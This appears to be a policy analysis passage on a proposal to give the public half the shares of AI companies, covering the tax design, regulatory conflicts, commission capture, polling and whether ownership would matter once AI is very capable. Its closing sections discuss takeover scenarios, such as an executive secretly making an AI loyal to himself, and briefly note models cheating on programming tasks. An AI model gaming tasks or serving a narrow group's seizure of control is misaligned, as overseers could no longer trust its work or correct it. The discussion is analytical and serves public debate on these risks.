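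The $200 million threshold would also lead many start-ups just below it to stop selling, at least for a while. A start-up worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but another $2 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion.

Congress could fix much of this by phasing in the tax as a company grew and having the fund pay for its half of any new shares. Paying for shares would make the public an investor that shares the costs, so the plan would need a budget, although Sanders presents it as costing taxpayers nothing.

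### A government that owns what it regulates

DeHaven also argues that the government can't remain a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. It already buys from them, taxes them and investigates them, and can prosecute them. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a new kind of model, and the delay would reduce the value of AI companies by 10%. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. Politicians who had promised voters those payments would have a reason to pressure the agency.

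The government already has some of this conflict, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned half the shares, its total interest would rise to about 60% of profits, but the conflict might not grow in proportion. Sanders's bill gives the votes to a separate commission and includes public safety among its goals. Norway also uses a separate agency to regulate an oil company that it mostly owns. However, a body that has to promote both safety and solvency will sometimes have to choose between them, and the bill doesn't rank them.

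Politicians might also capture the commission. The president would appoint its seven members, four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, but a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could appoint four loyal members and fill the other seats with sympathetic independents. The minority party's senior members on the relevant committees would have to be consulted about five of the seats but could not veto anyone.

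The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection may be weak because the Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of two other agencies since 2020. A captured commission could misuse money, and it could also press companies to change their products, for example by making their chatbots' answers more favorable to the government. The bill's requirement that the commission publish its votes every quarter would help, but that record would not include pressure applied in a private conversation with an executive.

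A government without shares can abuse its power too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe how executive branch orders forced Anthropic to suddenly take its Fable model offline. They use the case to argue that companies would be better off with clear rules and an independent commission. The case also shows that the government can have a great deal of control over a company without owning shares in it.

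### What the polls asked

Most Americans seem to like the idea of a public stake in AI, but their support depends heavily on how the question is worded. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a proposal for AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American ...". Support was 69% among the half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% among the half who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. This small difference could be due to chance.

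The question offered no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. It also didn't mention voting shares, board seats or compensation for the present owners. People are much less keen when asked about the government instead of the public. In Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company, and 56% disapproved. That poll was not about AI and came ten months earlier, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap.

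Control without ownership was more popular than ownership. In the same Verasight survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

### Shares in companies with very capable AI

All the proposals to share ownership assume that owning shares will still matter. At present, a shareholder whose company ignores the rules can go to court, and officials will enforce the court's decision. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans doubt that this arrangement would last. If AI systems ran most of the economy and the armed forces, they would respect shareholders' rights only if their developers had given them goals that required it. The public could then own half of every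 AI company and still depend on the few people who had set those goals. If the developers had failed to give the AI systems the goals they intended, everyone's shares might be worthless.

Others think property could survive. Developers already train models to follow written rules, which generally tell them to respect the law. Many of the people who could change those rules are rich and have good reasons to keep the present system of ownership, and a very fast transition would leave little time to design another. An executive who secretly wanted an AI loyal only to himself would also need help from the staff who train it. Several groups of senior researchers have left OpenAI and founded competitors, so its leaders can't count on that help.

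These are decent reasons to doubt that one executive could take over in secret. They apply less well to a whole company, or a company working with a government, because staff who would refuse to serve one person might accept goals that favoured their employer or their country. Models have also broken written rules, for instance by cheating on programming tasks, so such rules are no guarantee. Even without a seizure of property, the people who controlled the AI might let everyone else keep their shares and grow rich, and still make all the important decisions themselves.

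If this doubt is justified, the most valuable right would be to inspect the goals that developers give their models and to stop dangerous changes. The public would need this right early, while courts and officials could still enforce it. Sanders's commission could ask for it through its board members, but the bill doesn't require companies to grant it. Congress could give the same right to a regulator, who could also use it with developers too small for the tax.
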